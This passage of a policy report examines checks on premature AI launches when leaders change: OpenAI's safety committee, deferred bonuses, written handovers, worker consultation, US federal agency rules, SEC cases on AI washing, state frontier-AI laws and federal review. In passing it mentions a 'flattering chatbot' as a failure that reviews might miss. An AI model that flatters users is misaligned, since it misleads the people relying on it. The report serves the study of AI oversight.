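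Most of the committee's weaknesses are practical. Its members are part-time directors, and *Not For Private Gain* found no public sign of staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, whose work at a US government centre for AI standards gives him relevant experience. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

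A new chief executive could reorganise the people who supply the committee's information without changing the committee's powers. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave its duties to other groups. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra about six weeks later, so it could still stop a model after the reorganisation. A leader could also define "safety and security" narrowly, since OpenAI has not published how it interprets the phrase.

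### Judging leaders on later results

A board can remove much of the reward for rushing a launch by waiting to give credit until it can see how the system performs. When it approves the system, it records what the leader expects the system to achieve. Perhaps 12 or 18 months later, it bases part of the leader's bonus on error rates, costs and complaints from real use, even if the leader has left. This addresses career concerns, and in the worked launch decision it would remove the credit that made launching early attractive.

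There is little direct evidence that delaying leaders' bonuses would hold back AI launches that are not ready. Ellul and Yerramilli found no link between a bank's tail risk and how strongly its chief executive's pay depended on the share price, which suggests that changing pay alone may do little. After a long delay, the bonus also depends on luck and other people's decisions, so leaders may see it as a lottery. New leaders have a good opportunity to weaken this check because they negotiate their contracts when the board most wants to hire them. Leaders could also avoid blame by approving nothing, unless the board also reviews whether delaying a launch caused harm.

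### A written handover at succession

When a leader leaves, the people who run each AI system could list its known faults, missed targets, open complaints and fallback plan. Someone independent would check the list, the departing leader would sign it, and the new leader would have a month or two to repair, limit or stop each system. This would reduce the chance that a new leader expands a weak system after seeing only a polished demonstration. New leaders would also find it harder to blame their predecessors for faults they had known about and ignored themselves.

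Evidence from hospitals is encouraging but indirect. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) studied nine hospitals that introduced a standard way for doctors to hand over patients, in writing and in person. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable injuries by 30%. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. Doctors also practice handovers every day, while a company may change its chief executive only once in seven years.

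A departing leader has an incentive to leave embarrassing faults off the list, and a new one can choose not to read it. A dated list would still help the board, and any later investigator, establish who knew what. But knowing about a fault is not enough if nobody has to act on it, as New York's MyCity chatbot showed.

### Consulting workers

The staff who will use a system often know things that executives don't. A useful consultation with them starts before the organisation signs a contract or announces job cuts. Staff try the system during normal shifts and report faults, and managers respond with data. This affects what the board expects, because directors hear from someone other than the leader whose target depends on the launch.

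At Commonwealth Bank, union members helped reverse job cuts, but only after the bank announced them. A Starbucks spokesperson told Fortune that the company listens closely to staff feedback. Even so, it kept the app for more than seven months after the rollout ended. Both cases suggest that workers can help reverse a bad decision, and that consulting them earlier might have prevented it.

Under section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of its staff-elected works council before it introduces technology to monitor workers' behaviour or performance. If the employer and council cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. Many AI systems record what their users do, so the rule can delay a launch for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

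Workers also have their own interests. Call-centre staff may describe a good chatbot as unreliable because it threatens their jobs. A new leader who suspects this may ignore all complaints, or consult staff only after making the decision. Asking staff to report specific errors that a third party can check gives managers less excuse to dismiss their complaints.

### Rules for US federal agencies

On 3 April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The rules address pressure from political leaders, although the memorandum also directs agencies to adopt AI faster.

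Before using a high-impact AI system, an agency must test it in conditions close to real use and assess its likely effects. Afterwards, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators, keep human oversight and give those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. They must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet these minimum practices, which few other American rules on AI require.

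However, the agency mostly enforces this against itself. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement by finding in writing that it would increase overall risks or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and review it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, time-limited pilots can also avoid some requirements if the officer certifies them.

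A new agency head could therefore choose an obedient AI officer, extend a pilot or decide that a system is not high-impact and so exempt from the stricter rules. That last decision can depend on how the system is used. The rules for high-impact systems probably don't apply when an FDA reviewer uses the agency's assistant, Elsa, only to tidy up a summary, but they might well apply if Elsa's output largely determined which factories the agency inspected. Published waivers would at least let outsiders see whether exemptions rise after a change of leader.

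### Action against false claims to investors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can act when a company misleads investors about its AI. Its staff investigate whether the product did what the company said, and may then bring a case or settle. This makes misleading investors riskier, but the SEC does not decide whether an AI system is ready for customers.

The SEC's order of 14 January 2025 against Presto Automation concerned a voice system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had not told investors that another company supplied the speech recognition in its first commercial units. It later claimed that its own version eliminated the need for human order-taking, although most orders still needed human help. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and poor finances.

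The human helpers may have improved the service for customers. Presto's offence was hiding them from investors, so the case is evidence of AI washing, not of a premature launch. Earlier, in March 2024, the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000 over false claims about using AI. These penalties are small, and there is no good evidence yet on whether they deter larger companies. A new leader can usually avoid such penalties by making vaguer promises.

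### State laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois regulate companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. Their laws mainly counter the pressure to launch early that comes from competition and the wish to impress investors, by penalizing companies that promise safety and then ignore the promise. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the dates for all three laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits.

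| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

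None of the three requires a developer to get a state official's approval before releasing a model. California came closer with SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

A duty to publish can still hold back a launch indirectly. SB 53 penalizes a company that breaks its own framework, so an employee who objects to a release can point to a legal risk. But the penalty also gives a company a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain describes it as weaker than OpenAI's main policy because it omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger and mostly covers models released outside the company. OpenAI still followed the main policy when it slowed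 work on Astra.

A new leader could rewrite the framework before a difficult launch. California requires a company to publish any major change and the reasons for it within 30 days, but this does not prevent the change. The Illinois audits may be harder to avoid, but the first are more than a year away, and an auditor who depends on the company for future work may be reluctant to criticise it.

### Federal power to stop a model

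The federal government has already held back models without using these laws. In June 2026, the Trump administration cited national security and forced Anthropic to take its Mythos model and a companion model offline under an emergency export-control directive. The same month, a memo about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 said the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

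The formal process is weaker. Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues criticised the government's standards as opaque and its actions as unpredictable (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Companies can't easily prepare for a review if they don't know its standards. A president can also change the policy quickly, which makes this check vulnerable to turnover in government as well as at AI companies. And because the government's concern is national security, the review would be unlikely to stop a flattering chatbot or a bad stock-counting app.

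### When checks do more harm than good

Even a fairly accurate check will block some systems that are ready. Suppose 30 of 100 AI systems are not ready, and a check stops 80% of those but also 10% of the ready ones. It correctly stops 24 systems and wrongly stops 7. If only 5 of the 100 were not ready, the same check would correctly stop 4 and wrongly stop 9 or 10. An organisation whose teams already test carefully therefore gains less from another check and may lose more through delay.

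Box-ticking adds work without making a system safer. A team can complete a risk assessment without learning how often its system fails, and the signed form may then make managers overconfident. For a system that counts stock, managers would learn more from having an independent checker recount one shelf than from several pages of assurances. Reviewers also need enough time and data to reject a launch, and if they never reject one, the board should find out why.

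Managers who dislike a new system can also use a gate to protect the old way of working, by demanding near-perfect accuracy from the system without ever having measured the old process. At Starbucks, a rule that the app must make no mistakes would have kept staff counting by hand forever, even if they made more errors than the app. Applying the same test to both methods prevents this. A deadline for the reviewers also helps, as long as missing it sends the decision to the board instead of approving the launch automatically.
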